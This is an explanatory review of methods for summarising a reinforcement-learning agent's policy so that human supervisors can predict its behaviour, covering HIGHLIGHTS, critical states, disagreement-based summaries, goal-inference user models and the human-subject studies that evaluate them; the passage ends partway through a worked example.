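# Summarising an AI agent's policy with computational models of what the user understands

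## What a policy summary is and why a supervisor might need one

A policy summary is a small, chosen sample of an AI agent's behaviour, meant to let a person predict what the agent will do in situations outside the sample. The agent may be any system that acts repeatedly as its circumstances change, such as a robot, a self-driving car, a game-playing program or software that recommends medical treatment.

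People often have to make decisions about an agent before they have much experience of it. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) mentions choosing between agents that do the same job, approving an agent's strategy, and deciding how much it may do on its own. Someone who supervises a running agent must also judge when to step in. These decisions depend on what the agent would do in situations that have not yet come up, and there are far too many for anyone to review. A self-driving car, for example, acts on speed, weather, road conditions and the readings of many sensors, and even an experienced driver has met only a fraction of the possible combinations.

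Watching an agent for a while is a poor substitute for a policy summary because much of what the agent does is uninformative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A viewer may give up before seeing anything useful. In their experiment, participants watched short clips of two agents playing the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and chose one to play on their behalf. Clips from the start of play misled people most when the two agents differed most in skill, perhaps because the strongest agent took more risks early on. Statistics are also insufficient. As Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) observe in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still does not know which situations the car cannot handle.

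### The basic terms

Suppose a robot delivers parcels across a few city streets. Its *state* is a description of its situation at one moment, consisting of its location, its charge, the colour of the nearest traffic light and the distance to the nearest car. Its *actions* are the moves it can make, such as going on, waiting or turning. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A *trajectory* is a record of each state on a trip from depot to door and the action the robot took in it.

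A *reward* is a number that scores what happens at each step. Suppose the robot earns 20 points for a delivered parcel, loses 1 for every minute on the road and loses 100 for a collision. These numbers are its *reward weights*, and training pushes the policy towards the highest total. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities that each action leads to each next state, form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for this kind of agent.

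The *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total future reward expected after taking that action in that state and following the policy from then on. Suppose the robot is at a red light and will reach the door in four minutes if it crosses at once or five if it waits. Crossing on red carries a one-in-ten chance of a collision, which for simplicity does not stop the delivery. Waiting has a Q-value of 20 − 5 = 15, and crossing has a Q-value of 20 − 4 − (0.1 × 100) = 6. The path later forks around a flower bed, and both branches reach the door in three minutes, so both actions have a Q-value of 17. The Q-values differ by nine points at the light and by none at the flower bed, which suggests that the light is the better moment to show a new supervisor. One family of methods picks moments by gaps of this kind.

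### Conveying a whole policy in advance

Most work on explaining agents deals with a single decision after the fact, such as why a robot stopped where it did. Amir and colleagues contrast this with a policy summary, which describes beforehand how the agent is likely to behave in general. In their medical example, an explanation of a single decision gives the reasons a system prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient, while a summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the system would give each of them. A doctor could fully understand the explanation and still have no idea what the system would do for the next patient. A summary on its own gives no reasons, so the two work well together.

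These are usually called local and global explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and puts summaries among the methods that explain a policy as a whole. The other main approach in that group is to make the policy itself readable, for instance as a decision tree or a set of rules. The survey lists 88 works of that sort and fewer than 30 on summaries. A set of rules covers every state, but the reader has to work through it. Amir and colleagues prefer to show behaviour because people find it hard to predict what a system will do from its logic, though the reader then has to infer everything the summary omits.

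Most of this work refers back to a framework that Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne proposed in *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018) and in a longer paper the following year. They proposed it without running an experiment, and it divides the task into three parts.

*State extraction* means choosing which situations to show. The choice can be based on the agent's Q-values, how varied the situations are, and how often they occur. Another method is to have people program their own strategies for the same task, then find the situations that their programs treat differently. The 2019 version adds the option of choosing the examples from which a learner could best work out the rest of the policy.

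*State representation* is the translation of the agent's inputs into terms the user can understand. A search-and-rescue robot may run on raw sensor readings, while its operator thinks about a map and the places where a building might collapse. Whether two situations count as similar depends on the features used to describe them, so the representation affects which examples look redundant and what a person concludes from each one.

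The *interface* is how the person views and interacts with the summary. Video suits a physical robot, and charts with the chosen action beside them suit an investment agent. Amir and colleagues also want users to be able to ask for situations that the summary skipped. They suggest that a system might begin with a very simple summary, test how the user generalises from it, and adjust what it shows next.

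### The selection problem

Stated in words, the problem is to pick, out of everything the agent does, a fixed number of items such that the policy a person infers from them comes as close as possible to the real one. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write it like this (with the symbols slightly rearranged):

$$\max_{T \subseteq \mathcal{D},\; |T| = k} \; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^{*}\big)$$

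Here π\* is the agent's true policy, and 𝒟 is the full collection of state-action pairs that demonstrate it. T is the summary, and k is the number of pairs it may contain. M is the *user model*, a computational model of how a person draws conclusions from examples. Given T, M produces the *reconstruction* π̂(T, M), which is the policy such a person would expect the agent to follow. ρ measures how similar the reconstruction is to π\*.

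The items can be whole trajectories instead of single pairs. Amir and Amir select trajectories because a single moment is often hard to interpret without what came before and after it. Their Ms. Pac-Man summaries had five clips of 40 steps each. One can also fix a guarantee and look for the smallest summary that meets it. Either way, exhaustive search is infeasible because there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five states from a thousand. Lage and colleagues build their summaries greedily, adding whichever item helps most at each step.

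The choice of ρ matters too. Lage and colleagues use both the share of unseen states in which the reconstruction gives the right action and the difference in reward between the two policies. These measures can disagree. For the delivery robot, a reconstruction that is wrong at every flower bed gets many actions wrong but loses no reward, while one that is wrong only at red lights gets few actions wrong but loses a lot of reward.

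M is the difficult symbol. Without it π̂ is undefined, because a set of examples does not imply any particular policy until somebody generalises from it. Suppose a summary shows the delivery robot waiting at a red light while a car approaches, and then rolling along an empty pavement. Two users who see this same accurate summary could disagree about what the robot will do at a crossing with no light and a car in the distance. One reasons about goals, decides that the robot puts safety ahead of speed, and expects it to wait. The other looks for the most similar example, sees no red light at the crossing, and expects it to go. Researchers have built user models of both types. The goal-based models use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward weights from its behaviour.

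Accurate examples can mislead people. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) showed participants a simulated car that merged either in front of another vehicle or behind it, depending on the traffic. Participants who had seen only one of the two manoeuvres did worse on tests of the other than participants who had seen neither. Those who had seen only one seemed to conclude that the car always merged that way.

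Some methods, such as those that rank moments by Q-values, leave M out of their equations. They rely on the unstated assumption that anyone will generalise correctly from high-stakes moments, whatever they believed beforehand. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticises such methods for ignoring the user's existing beliefs.

### How studies measure understanding

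**Predicting behaviour in unseen situations** is the measure closest to the formula. Lage and colleagues gave participants a summary and asked them to predict the agent's action in nine new states. In the 2017 driving study, Huang and colleagues showed participants four possible trajectories in each of six new traffic scenes and asked which one was the car's. They scored each answer by the participant's stated confidence, counted as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong.

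Such tests have a clear right answer, but their results depend heavily on which questions are asked. If the robot goes straight on in nine states out of ten, someone who has learned nothing can score well by always answering "straight on". Lage and colleagues guarded against this by picking test states so that each action was correct about equally often. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that the next action explains little when an agent needs hundreds of actions to reach its goal. They propose asking about the goal as well.

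Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested how well 100 participants could identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four different goals, one of which was to lose a life quickly. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 53.0% of the time with video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training, 34.9% with a forecast of future rewards, 28.7% with a sentence naming the next action, and 22.5% with a heat map of the influential parts of the screen. Video, the format most like a policy summary, worked best, but participants who used it still got nearly half the answers wrong.

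**Picking the better agent** resembles a decision that people face in practice. Amir and Amir used agents with 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes of training, whose average scores ranged from 2,262 to 3,826, so each comparison had a correct answer, and participants earned a small bonus for finding it. Success shows that a summary conveys relative skill, but not that the person could say what either agent would do next. The test can also fail when each agent is summarised separately. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the moments that matter most to both, which makes their summaries look alike.

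**Deciding when to take control** is the task closest to supervision. In the 2018 study by Huang and colleagues, participants saw how an agent behaved in its critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal, and then said whether they would take over in particular situations. The study used two driving policies, and people who had seen the critical states were more willing to take over from the worse one. People who had instead watched a minute of driving or seen a random selection of states did not make this distinction.

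An earlier experiment in the same paper, on the video game Pong, had less encouraging results. Some participants saw the agent act correctly in states much like the two critical test states, but almost half of them still chose to take control in the test states. They may have doubted that the agent would act correctly again, or they may have been cautious, since they were answering a question about a picture and taking control needlessly had no consequences for them. The measure cannot distinguish a wrong belief about the agent from a low tolerance for risk.

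**Self-rated understanding** is the easiest measure to collect, but the weakest. In the goal-identification experiment, people's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. Confidence in individual answers rose with accuracy for the training videos, but for the sentence naming the next action, people were wrong more often when they were more confident. Amir and Amir found a similar gap in one of their comparisons, where better summaries improved people's choices but left their confidence unchanged. They suspect that viewers of a short summary feel they have seen enough because they cannot know what it omitted. Ratings do show a designer what people like, and comparing them with an objective score can reveal overconfidence, which is itself dangerous in a supervisor.

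In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) extend the warning from ratings to proxy tasks. These are exercises, such as prediction quizzes, that stand in for the decision a person actually has to make.

### The argument for oversight

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, give safety as a motive, since a person who helps evaluate an agent can help guard against harm from failings in its training. The argument is that better-selected examples let a supervisor predict the agent's behaviour more accurately, and that this leads to better decisions about whether to deploy the agent, how much freedom to give it and when to intervene.

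Both steps are empirical claims, and either could fail. The first fails if the user model is wrong about how people generalise. The second fails if people predict correctly but take over anyway, or if they predict well in ordinary states but badly in the few where a decision depends on the prediction. Of the human studies described here, those by Lage and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues in 2017 measured only predictions, while those by Amir and Amir and by Huang and colleagues in 2018 measured only decisions. None followed the same people from prediction to decision, and none involved the language-model agents that many supervisors now deal with.

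## Choosing what to show without modelling the user

The simplest way to build a summary is to leave out the user model and show the moments when the agent's choice of action most affects its reward. A program can pick these moments using the agent's own Q-values, which estimate this effect. But bad estimates lead to a poor selection, and an agent that needs close supervision may well have bad estimates.

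### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir call their algorithm HIGHLIGHTS. It scores the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Researchers had already used this score to decide when one agent should give advice to another that is still learning. HIGHLIGHTS applies it while the agent runs in a simulator:

1. Let the agent act, and compute I(s) at every step.
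2. If the summary has fewer than k clips, add a clip around s. If it is full, add one only if I(s) beats the lowest score in the summary, and drop the clip with that score.
3. Fill the clip with the states just before and after s. In the experiments, ten of each clip's 40 steps came after s.
4. Skip the next 50 states so that clips do not overlap, then go back to comparing scores.
5. Stop after a fixed number of games (50 in the experiments).

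Working in a single pass saves time and memory, and lets the algorithm run while the agent is still training. But it also means that if a fairly important state comes up 20 steps before a far more important one, the algorithm keeps the first and skips the second.

The basic version can also fill the summary with similar clips. Suppose the delivery robot's summary has room for two clips. The robot meets dozens of red lights with gaps of about 9, and once has to decide whether to recharge, with a gap of 6. Both clips will show red lights. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead finds the state in the summary that most resembles the new one, and replaces that state only if the new one scores higher. Each new red light is then compared with the red light already in the summary, so the recharging clip stays.

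However, the recharging clip must enter the summary before red lights fill it. If the summary already consists of two red lights, the recharging state has to score higher than the one it resembles more, and it scores 6 against 9. So the variant keeps variety that is already in the summary, but it can exclude something new. It also needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their feature values.

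Amir and Amir tested both versions by having people choose between Ms. Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. In the first experiment, 40 participants saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from the start of play, and random clips. Their odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. Odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so these ratios look larger than the change in accuracy. For example, at a ratio of 2.38, someone who chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips would do so 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

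Random clips are the tougher baseline, and the advantage over them was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir think the two weakest agents were too alike to tell apart with any summary, and that the weakest and the strongest were easy to tell apart even from random clips.

The advantage over random clips was clearer in the second experiment, which had 48 participants. The odds ratios were 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for the diversity variant. The variant beat HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes, where the odds ratio was 4.2. Participants often explained their choice by saying they had seen the weaker agent get caught or the stronger one eat ghosts.

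Confidence again did not track accuracy. On the easiest pair, the diversity variant made people more confident than the basic version did, but not significantly more accurate.

### Critical states

The 2018 paper by Huang and colleagues starts from the same intuition but measures it differently. It defines a *critical state* in two ways. One definition needs only the policy: a state is critical if the agent's action probabilities there have low entropy, meaning that the agent nearly always takes one of a few actions. The other uses Q-values and compares the best action with the average one:

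$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Here |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold that the designer sets. The left side is the expected loss from picking one action at random.

The entropy definition works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice of action doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent extra reward for acting unpredictably, so it acts predictably only where the choice affects its reward. But they still found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

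To avoid near-duplicates, they recorded 10,000 steps of simulated driving, kept the most critical 10% of states, and grouped these into ten clusters by similarity in the neural network's internal features. They then showed people the most critical state from each cluster. Because the clustering considers all the candidates together, the order in which they came up matters much less than in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

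The choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose state X has four actions with Q-values of 10, 9, 9 and −20, and state Y has four with Q-values of 10, −10, −10 and −10.

| Score | State X | State Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (HIGHLIGHTS) | 30 | 20 | X |
| Best minus mean (critical states) | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − (−5) = 15 | Y |
| Best minus second best (a later version of HIGHLIGHTS) | 1 | 20 | Y |

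In X, three of the four actions are fine and one is disastrous, while in Y only one action is good. A supervisor who worries about rare but disastrous mistakes would want to see X. One who wants to know whether the agent has learned anything would learn more from Y, because an agent acting at random would choose well three times out of four in X but only one time in four in Y. Amir and Amir concede that the worst action is a poor reference point when there are many actions, since an agent may never consider taking it.

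None of these scores measures what the agent is trying to achieve. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that the states the HIGHLIGHTS score picks out are not necessarily ones the agent aims to reach. In its Pac-Man examples, the high-scoring states had Pac-Man right beside food or close to a ghost.

Huang and colleagues intend critical states to help a supervisor decide when to take over from the agent. She can ignore any situation that she does not consider critical herself. If she considers a situation critical and has seen the agent handle something similar, she can leave the agent in control. If she considers it critical but nothing similar appeared among the agent's critical states, she should take over at once, which requires her to notice what is missing from the summary.

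Their Pong experiment, with 72 participants, suggests that people are bad at this. The researchers hand-picked sets of critical states, each with at most one fault. A set in which the agent made a wrong move lowered people's trust sharply (p < 0.0001). Leaving out one kind of critical state, or including a state where little was at stake, had no significant effect on trust. People shown a set with either of these two faults took control somewhat more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Each of the six groups had only about 12 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

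The driving experiment had 60 participants and used two policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations. Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more ready to take over from the less trained policy than from the other (p = 0.001). They also reported less trust in it, but that difference was not significant.

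An attentive viewer could also spot the worse policy fairly easily, because little was at stake in at least two of its critical states, and its critical states came from simpler traffic on average. The study does not show what people would do if a bad policy's critical states all looked sensible. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts a heavy burden on the user, and suggest modelling how people generalise from critical states so that the system can show extra examples where they would go wrong.

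### Showing where two agents differ

A summary can also fit the user's task without any model of the user's reasoning. Someone choosing between two agents needs to see where they differ, and separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries may not show that. So in *I Don't Think So*, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir build a single summary from the two agents' disagreements.

The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm runs one agent, the Leader, and checks at every step what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. When the two would act differently, the Disagreer takes over for a few steps and the algorithm records where it goes. The algorithm then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the Leader. Afterwards it repeats the process with the roles swapped, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

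Many disagreements are trivial. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, and both end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks each disagreement by how far apart it leaves the two agents:

$$\text{Im} = \big|V(s_L) - V(s_D)\big|, \qquad V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)$$

Here s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach after the same number of steps. V_L and V_D are the agents' own estimates of how good a state is, after the algorithm rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. The summary shows the five highest-ranking disagreements, with both agents on screen together, and leaves out clips that overlap too much.

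The score is high when both agents' estimates favour the same end state, but conflicting estimates cancel. For example, if the Leader's estimates for the two end states are 0.9 and 0.1, and the Disagreer's are 0.1 and 0.9, the total for each end state is 1 and the importance is zero. The summary could therefore omit a fundamental disagreement between two agents with opposite goals.

Amitai and Amir first tested the method on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They used three agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Some of the 74 participants saw disagreements between the agents, and the others saw a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, made with the best-minus-second-best score. The disagreement group picked the better agent significantly more often than the HIGHLIGHTS group for all three pairs. Comments from the HIGHLIGHTS group suggest that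 many had marked down the best agent as indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which its frog jumped around between logs.

Their second study had weaker results. It asked 45 people which simulated car had more of a given trait. The cars had different priorities, such as keeping their distance or driving fast in the right-hand lane. Disagreements gave a significant advantage for only one pair of cars, and mostly by chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car all happened to show it in the right-hand lane. Participants had no clear preference between the two kinds of summary. Conflicting estimates may have cancelled out because the cars had different goals, but the study did not examine this.

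In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières found only two that summarise the differences between policies. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) applies the idea to a single agent that changes over time. In the study, people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the program proposed a new policy, which could be better or worse than the old one.

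Some participants learned only that the agent had changed. Others watched the old and new policies side by side, either on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The board with the biggest difference best helped participants judge whether the update had worked. It helped most when the update had made the agent worse, which people tend to miss because they assume their feedback was useful. Solomon and colleagues computed the score difference using the points that participants knew the task awarded, not the agent's own values.

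### When the agent's own values are wrong

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states have no such outside standard. Suppose the delivery robot is at its red light. With accurate Q-values, waiting is worth 15 and crossing is worth 6, a gap of 9. If its training never included a collision, its Q-values won't account for the harm a collision would do. Crossing might then have a value of 16 and waiting 15, so the robot crosses, and the gap shrinks to 1. A wrong turn that adds four minutes to the trip has a gap of 4. HIGHLIGHTS will therefore fill the summary with turns and leave out the light, so the supervisor will see that the robot navigates well but not that it crosses on red.

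Amir and Amir recognise the problem, and it may have affected their results. Participants rated HIGHLIGHTS clips as significantly more helpful than random ones only when the clips came from the best-trained agent. The weaker agents may have had fewer skills to show, or their Q-values may have been too inaccurate for HIGHLIGHTS to find the right moments. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

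Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to a direct test. They trained one Frogger agent with a penalty of 10,000 points for dying in the river, compared with 200 for other agents. It learned never to jump onto the logs, so it never got across. They summarised this agent and two others in 11 ways. Some summaries used the situations each agent valued most or least, some used its most or least common situations, and others used mixtures. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77.

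None of the summaries exposed the flaw. Participants thought the agent needed practice everywhere, when its problem was getting onto the logs. However, this result is harder to interpret because Sequeira and Gervasio used the number of deaths in each region to determine where an agent needed practice. An agent that never enters the river never dies there, so a participant who correctly named the river would have lost marks.

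The results for the other two agents are easier to interpret. Summaries that showed only good moments or only bad ones misled people about what the agents could do. A mix of common and rare situations worked better. Adding more kinds of moment did not always help, since people who saw the summary with one clip of every kind were the least confident and often wrong.

Choosing situations by how often they come up does not rely on Q-values, so it still works when those values are bad. But it can only choose from situations the agent reaches. If the Frogger agent never tries to cross the river, no way of ranking clips can show it crossing. Saulières describes two methods that change where the agent starts. Frost and colleagues (2022) use a separate exploring policy to reach situations that the agent did not meet in training, and then let the agent take over. Altmann and colleagues (2024) use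 an evolutionary algorithm to vary the starting state until they have a diverse set of runs.

Amir and Amir suggest another remedy, which is to combine the importance scores of several agents. Disagreement-based summaries already do something similar. If a second robot waits at red lights, the two disagree at every one, whatever the first robot's Q-values are. But if both robots have the same flaw, they don't disagree at red lights, so the summary never shows one.

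Some newer measures refine the Q-value gap without dealing with this problem. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) multiply the gap by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, then average the result over a whole run. They used this measure to rank runs collected throughout training in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The five top-ranked runs had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The runs ranked highest by the plain gap had an average reward of 117 and lasted until the 1,000-step limit.

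The new measure is clearly better at finding successful runs, but a supervisor may learn more from the failures. Sequeira and Gervasio also found that showing people only good moments misleads them. Clifford and colleagues did not test their method on people, and both parts of their score still come from the agent's own estimates.

Importance can also be measured by what actually happens. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *true criticality* of a moment as the reward an agent can expect to lose if it takes a certain number of random actions in a row. Measuring this requires many simulated runs, so they use the results to calibrate a score that takes less computation. From that score they derive a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent could take while its loss very probably stays within a set limit.

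For one agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of its losses. Someone who supervised only those moments could in principle prevent almost half of the losses. However, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, reports that the easily computed scores often have a noisy relationship to true criticality, so they can be wrong about individual moments.

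*CARL* (2025) applies a similar approach to language-model agents that answer questions by searching for information. It resamples the agent's action at a given state and measures how much the final reward varies. In more than half of 294 states from 70 tasks, the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. The method doesn't need Q-values, so it can be used with agents that have none.

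Both approaches use real outcomes, but they can still miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. The delivery robot always crosses on red, which is really worth 6, while waiting is worth 15. Choosing between the two at random is worth 10.5 on average, which is 4.5 more than the robot gets by crossing. Its true criticality at the light is therefore −4.5, and the light looks like a place where the robot can safely be left alone. Resampling can miss the mistake too, because an agent that always crosses never produces a sample in which it waits.

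Catching such a mistake takes a comparison with something better than the agent. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states in this way, as those where an improved policy π departs furthest from the current policy π₀:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big)$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two policies have the same action probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. If the robot crosses on red 90% of the time and an improved policy waits 90% of the time, the divergence at the light is about 1.76. At the flower bed, where both policies pick each branch half the time, it is zero.

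The paper uses the measure to improve agents and does not test it as a way of explaining them to people. It did find, however, that some states became critical only because the current policy was flawed, and that a baseline method overlooked such a state even though its input included that policy. The difficulty for a supervisor is obtaining the improved policy. It would not have to be better everywhere. For the delivery robot, a simple rule about stopping at red lights would be enough, but someone would first have to suspect that red lights were the problem.

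## Users modelled as inferring the agent's goals

People who watch an agent often try to infer its goals and use them to predict what it will do next. In their 2017 driving study, Huang and colleagues therefore built summaries from the examples that make it easiest for viewers to correctly infer the agent's reward weights. Under this approach, the stakes in a scene matter only if they make the weights easier to infer.

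When a self-driving car changes lanes on an empty road, a passenger can't tell whether it puts safety or speed first, because either kind of car would move over in much the same way. If there is another vehicle in the next lane, a car that puts safety first brakes and merges behind it, while one that puts speed first accelerates and cuts in. A passenger who sees the car cut in can infer that it favours speed, and can make a fair guess about how it will treat a slow driver ahead. She doesn't need to know the exact weights it gives to safety and speed, only roughly how much of one it will give up for the other.

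### Evidence that people reason this way

Planning runs from a goal to the actions that achieve it. Psychologists use the term *inverse planning* for the reverse, in which an observer starts from the actions and works back to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people do this. They showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, and told them it was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each of three marked goals was. The researchers compared these ratings with a model that expects the alien to take an efficient route most of the time, and then applies Bayes' rule:

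$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, maze}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, maze}) \; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{maze})$$

The first term on the right is high when the actions are an efficient way to reach the goal. The second is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the alien went around the wall, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached more quickly through the gap. They did not draw this conclusion from the same route when the wall was solid, so they were taking into account routes that the alien could have chosen but didn't.

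The best version of the model, which allows the alien to change its goal occasionally, had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings. A crude rule, that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards, did almost as well (0.96) because the two give the same answer on most paths. Their predictions differed when the alien's latest steps fitted two goals equally well but its earlier route, which the crude rule does not use, favoured one of them. In those cases, participants used the earlier route, as the model predicts.

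Another of their experiments is closer to a policy summary. In it, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien, and after each one they judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. In some conditions every journey passed through the same out-of-the-way spot. A model that allows for one stop on the way to the final goal had a correlation of 0.96 with people's predictions, compared with about zero for a model with only a final goal and 0.54 for an adapted version of the crude rule. People became surer that the alien meant to visit the spot when the detour was longer and when more journeys shared it. An earlier version of the theory, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) set out in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, also used inferred goals to predict how an agent would act in new situations.

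People start inferring goals from behaviour in infancy. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which six-month-old babies treated simple human movements as having a goal and expected later movements to have the same goal. Babies under a year old did the same with shapes moving on a screen. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in their review *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, describe the general pattern as a "naïve utility calculus", meaning that people assume others weigh what they want against what it takes to get it.

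These results show that people can reason this way, but the maze experiments made it easy. The instructions said that the aliens were intelligent and, in the first experiment, that each had a goal. Choosing among three marked goals is also much simpler than judging how a car trades safety against speed. The correlations are with average ratings, so they don't show that each person reasoned as the model describes.

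In one part of *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), 25 people learned the policies of two grid-world robots and wrote 363 explanations of their answers, which two coders sorted by type. Fifteen people mostly wrote about rewards and costs, and only two mostly referred to earlier examples. The other eight mostly restated the task, said how confused or confident they were, or wrote something else. The people who focused on rewards and costs predicted the robots' behaviour better than most of the other groups.

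Narayan takes this as support for the goal-inference model. It is some support, but each comparison group had one to four people. All participants had also learned from examples that a program selected for a learner who infers rewards. Those examples may have encouraged participants to reason that way, or favoured people already inclined to do so.

### From exact to approximate inference

The user model of Huang and colleagues applies the same Bayesian reasoning to reward weights. Let θ be a candidate set of weights and θ\* the true set. Let φ(ξ) be the total of each feature along a trajectory ξ, such as time spent close to other cars, so that the trajectory's reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(ξ). The viewer starts with a belief P(θ) about which weights are likely. She then sees the agent's trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ in n different scenes, and updates her belief:

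$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

A program, which researchers call the teacher, picks the scenes that most increase the viewer's belief in θ\*. It adds one scene at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if no further scene would help. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* describes such methods as a kind of Bayesian theory of mind. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

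The important term, P(ξ|θ), is how plausible the viewer would find a trajectory ξ if the agent's weights were θ. With *exact inference*, it is 1 if no other trajectory would earn more reward under θ, and 0 otherwise. The viewer therefore permanently rules out θ after seeing a single trajectory that is even slightly suboptimal under θ.

A person can't do exact inference, because she doesn't see the precise trajectory and can't distinguish the best manoeuvre from one that is almost as good. Huang and colleagues therefore define two kinds of *approximate inference*, both of which use a distance d between the trajectory she saw and the best trajectory under θ. In the threshold version, she rejects θ only if d is greater than a tolerance τ. In the probabilistic version, she never rejects θ outright but multiplies her belief in it by exp(−λd), so her belief falls more when d or λ is larger.

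They tried three ways of measuring the distance. The *reward distance* is the reward that an agent with weights θ would lose by following the observed trajectory instead of its own best one:

$$d(\theta) = \theta \cdot \phi(\xi_{\theta}) - \theta \cdot \phi(\xi_{\text{seen}})$$

The *Euclidean distance* is the average gap between the two trajectories at matching moments. The *strategy distance* is zero if both trajectories use the same manoeuvre, such as merging in front, and infinite if they don't.

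Comparing trajectories by reward, Euclidean distance or strategy can give very different results. If the delivery robot goes left around the flower bed when it would have gone right under a candidate goal, the reward distance is zero but the Euclidean distance may be a metre or more. If it enters a crossing just before the light turns green instead of just after, the two trajectories almost coincide but the reward distance may be large. Passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare counts as the same strategy as passing with a metre to spare, although few people watching would treat the two alike.

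When it uses the reward distance, the probabilistic version is mathematically the same as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method by which robots learn from human demonstrations. That method allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, whereas here the viewer is imprecise. Lage and colleagues adopted it as their goal-based user model.

An example shows how much the choice between exact and approximate inference matters. Suppose a viewer considers it equally likely that the delivery robot avoids both pedestrians and puddles, only pedestrians, or only puddles. The first description is true. Scene A has a pedestrian in the way and a small puddle near the kerb. Scene B has a large puddle in the way and a pedestrian off to one side. The table gives the distance, in metres, between what the robot does and what it would do under each description.

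| | Avoids both (true) | Avoids only pedestrians | Avoids only puddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Scene B | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

An exact viewer needs only scene A. Neither of the false descriptions fits perfectly, so she rejects both and is certain of the truth.

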